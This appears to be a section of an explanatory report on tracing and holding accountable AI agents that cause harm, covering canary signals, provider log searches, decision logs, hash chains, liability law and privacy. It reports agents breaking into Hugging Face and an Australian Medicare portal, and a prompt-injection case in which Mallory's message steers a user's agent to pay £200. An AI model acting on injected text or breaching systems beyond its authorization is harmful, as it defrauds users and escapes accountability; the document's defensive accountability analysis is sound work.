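A person harmed by someone else's agent first needs to know whose agent it was. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) points out that the evidence is usually split between two parties. The victim sees the agent's messages or network traffic, but not the account behind them. The company that hosts the model has logs connected to an account, but doesn't see what the agent does in the outside world. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face was reconstructing the attack while OpenAI was separately investigating unusual activity in its own test. The source became clear only when the companies connected their two investigations.

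Investigators can already trace single incidents by combining records from several companies. Chocron and colleagues argue that this won't keep up with large numbers of agents, and propose a faster method based on canaries, which are distinctive signals placed where the agent will read them:

1. A victim reports the agent to an authority, such as the police or a platform's abuse team.
2. The authority secretly picks several signals and puts them in something the agent is about to read, such as a reply to its message.
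3. It notes when the agent reads them and sends the signals and a narrow time window to the company that hosts the model.
4. The company searches its logs for a session that contains enough of the signals, and finds the account.

The narrow window saves work and also prevents false matches. Suppose the authority uses five signals, and an unrelated session has an independent 10% chance of containing each. The chance that it contains all five is 1 in 100,000. A search of a million sessions would produce about ten false matches, while a search of a thousand would produce one only about 1% of the time. (These figures are invented.)

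If the operator isn't trying to hide, a signal can be a made-up reference code, which will appear word for word in the log. Chocron and colleagues report near-perfect detection in this case. A scammer could remove the code by running software that rewrites everything before the model sees it. For such operators, the researchers use signals carried by the meaning of the text, such as a particular combination of topic and tone in a phone call. The scammer's agent needs those details to keep the conversation going, so removing them makes it less effective. The researchers report that these signals withstood the rewriting they tested, and that agents that tried to evade them performed somewhat worse.

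The method works only while the agent is still reading. The agent in the Medicare breach had left months before anyone noticed, so Services Australia could have used a canary only if it had already put one in the portal. The method also depends on an honest hosting company that keeps logs, and it can't trace an agent whose operator runs the model on his own machines. A criminal who wants to avoid detection may therefore switch to an open model, if one is good enough for his purpose.

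Even a correct match identifies only an account. If Mallory's message hijacks a user's agent and makes it send spam, the trace leads to the user or the operator, not to Mallory. The trace is still useful, because the account holder can stop the agent and may have records that lead to Mallory. But a platform that treated the account holder as the culprit would be punishing a victim.

Agents could also carry identification from the start. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, with agent identity, authorization and security among its priorities, as Shapira and colleagues note. The same month, NIST's cybersecurity centre published a concept paper asking for comments on how to identify agents, delegate permissions to them and log their actions. With a common standard, a website could check who runs an agent and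 what its user has allowed before letting it in. This would help with disputes like Amazon's and with honest mistakes. Scammers would not show their agents' credentials, so websites would have to decide whether to turn away agents without any. Canaries would still be useful for tracing those that got through.

### What a decision log must contain

Once the trace reaches the operator, it has to explain what its agent did. In the case of the £200 that went to Mallory's account, 4471, the operator would need a record of the following:

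| What to record | In the payment to Mallory | What an investigator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Each text the model read, its source and the session it came from | The directory entry, Mallory's message and any saved memory | What could have influenced the payment |
| The user's exact request and limits | "Pay Alice £200, and look up her number" | What she authorized |
| The rule that let each source fill each field | None, if no rule covered account numbers | Whose authority the agent acted on |
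| The proposed call and the call that ran | £200 to account 4471, in both | Whether anything changed after the checks |
| Who approved it, when, and what the screen showed | The user, on a screen that didn't show where the number came from | Whether she had the facts she needed |
| The versions of the model, instructions and policy, and the saved state of the tools | Those in use when the agent paid | Whether an executed counterfactual is possible |

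Ordinary logs are more likely to lack the third row than any other. They may show that the agent had permission to pay, but to record whose authority it acted on, the program has to look up a rule before the payment and save the result. If nobody wrote such a rule, the empty entry shows that the operator left the choice of source to the model.

The log should also include calls the system blocked and requests the user rejected. If an agent tried to pay unknown accounts 50 times in a month, its operator can't easily claim that the next attempt was unforeseeable.

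The operator who keeps the log may also be the defendant, so others need a way to detect changes. A standard method is to give each entry a short code calculated from that entry and the code before it:

h_i = H(e_i ‖ h_{i−1})

e_i is entry number i, ‖ means joining two pieces of text, and H is a hash function, which turns any text into a code of fixed length. It is practically impossible to find a different text with the same code. If the operator alters the entry for the payment, that entry's code changes, and so does every later one. When the operator has regularly sent the latest code to an outside party, such as an auditor, the new codes won't match the auditor's copy. The method reveals changes made after the code was sent. It can't reveal that the program wrote a false entry to begin with or left one out.

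Companies may have a legal reason to keep good records. Under the Product Liability Directive, a court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence it holds, and must presume the product was defective if the defendant refuses. A company that never kept a log has nothing to disclose, so this rule could reward poor record-keeping. The Directive partly addresses this by letting courts presume a defect, or its causal link to the harm, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

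### The privacy cost

A log that could explain the payment to Mallory would contain the user's request, Alice's account number and whatever else was in the user's inbox when the agent searched it. Many of those emails come from people who never agreed to use an agent. The log also puts in one place information that an intruder would otherwise have to gather from several, so keeping it to hold the operator accountable creates a new security risk.

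Operators can reduce this risk by keeping a hash of each text instead of the text. An investigator can then hash the user's copy of Mallory's email to confirm that the agent read exactly that message, but if the user has deleted the email, the hash won't help him find out what it contained. Hashing also gives little protection to short values unless the operator mixes in a secret key and stores it elsewhere. If an eight-digit account number is hashed without a key, an ordinary computer can hash all 100 million possibilities and find the match within minutes.

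Deleting logs early also protects privacy, but the Medicare case shows how it can leave a breach undiscovered. OpenAI found the breach by searching old runs and had documented it by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. If it had deleted its logs after 30 days, it would probably never have found the breach, and by Kwon's account, Services Australia might not have either. The company has since extended its review back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Information Age reports that the review covers around 50 petabytes of data and costs more than US$500,000 a day. The logs came from OpenAI's own tests, so keeping them presumably put few customers' privacy at risk. A bank or an email provider would find it much harder to justify a one-year retention period for everything its customers' agents read.

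Searches of the logs also need limits. Chocron and colleagues propose that hosting companies answer only authenticated requests from approved authorities, limit how many requests each authority can make, and record the requests for audit. The requests would also be kept secret from the agent's operator. This avoids warning a scammer, but an innocent account holder might never learn that someone searched her sessions. With canaries based on meaning, a false match could expose a stranger's conversation to investigators. The hosting company could reduce that harm by confirming the match itself and releasing only the account and the few messages that contain the signals. It would release the rest of the session only if a court ordered it.
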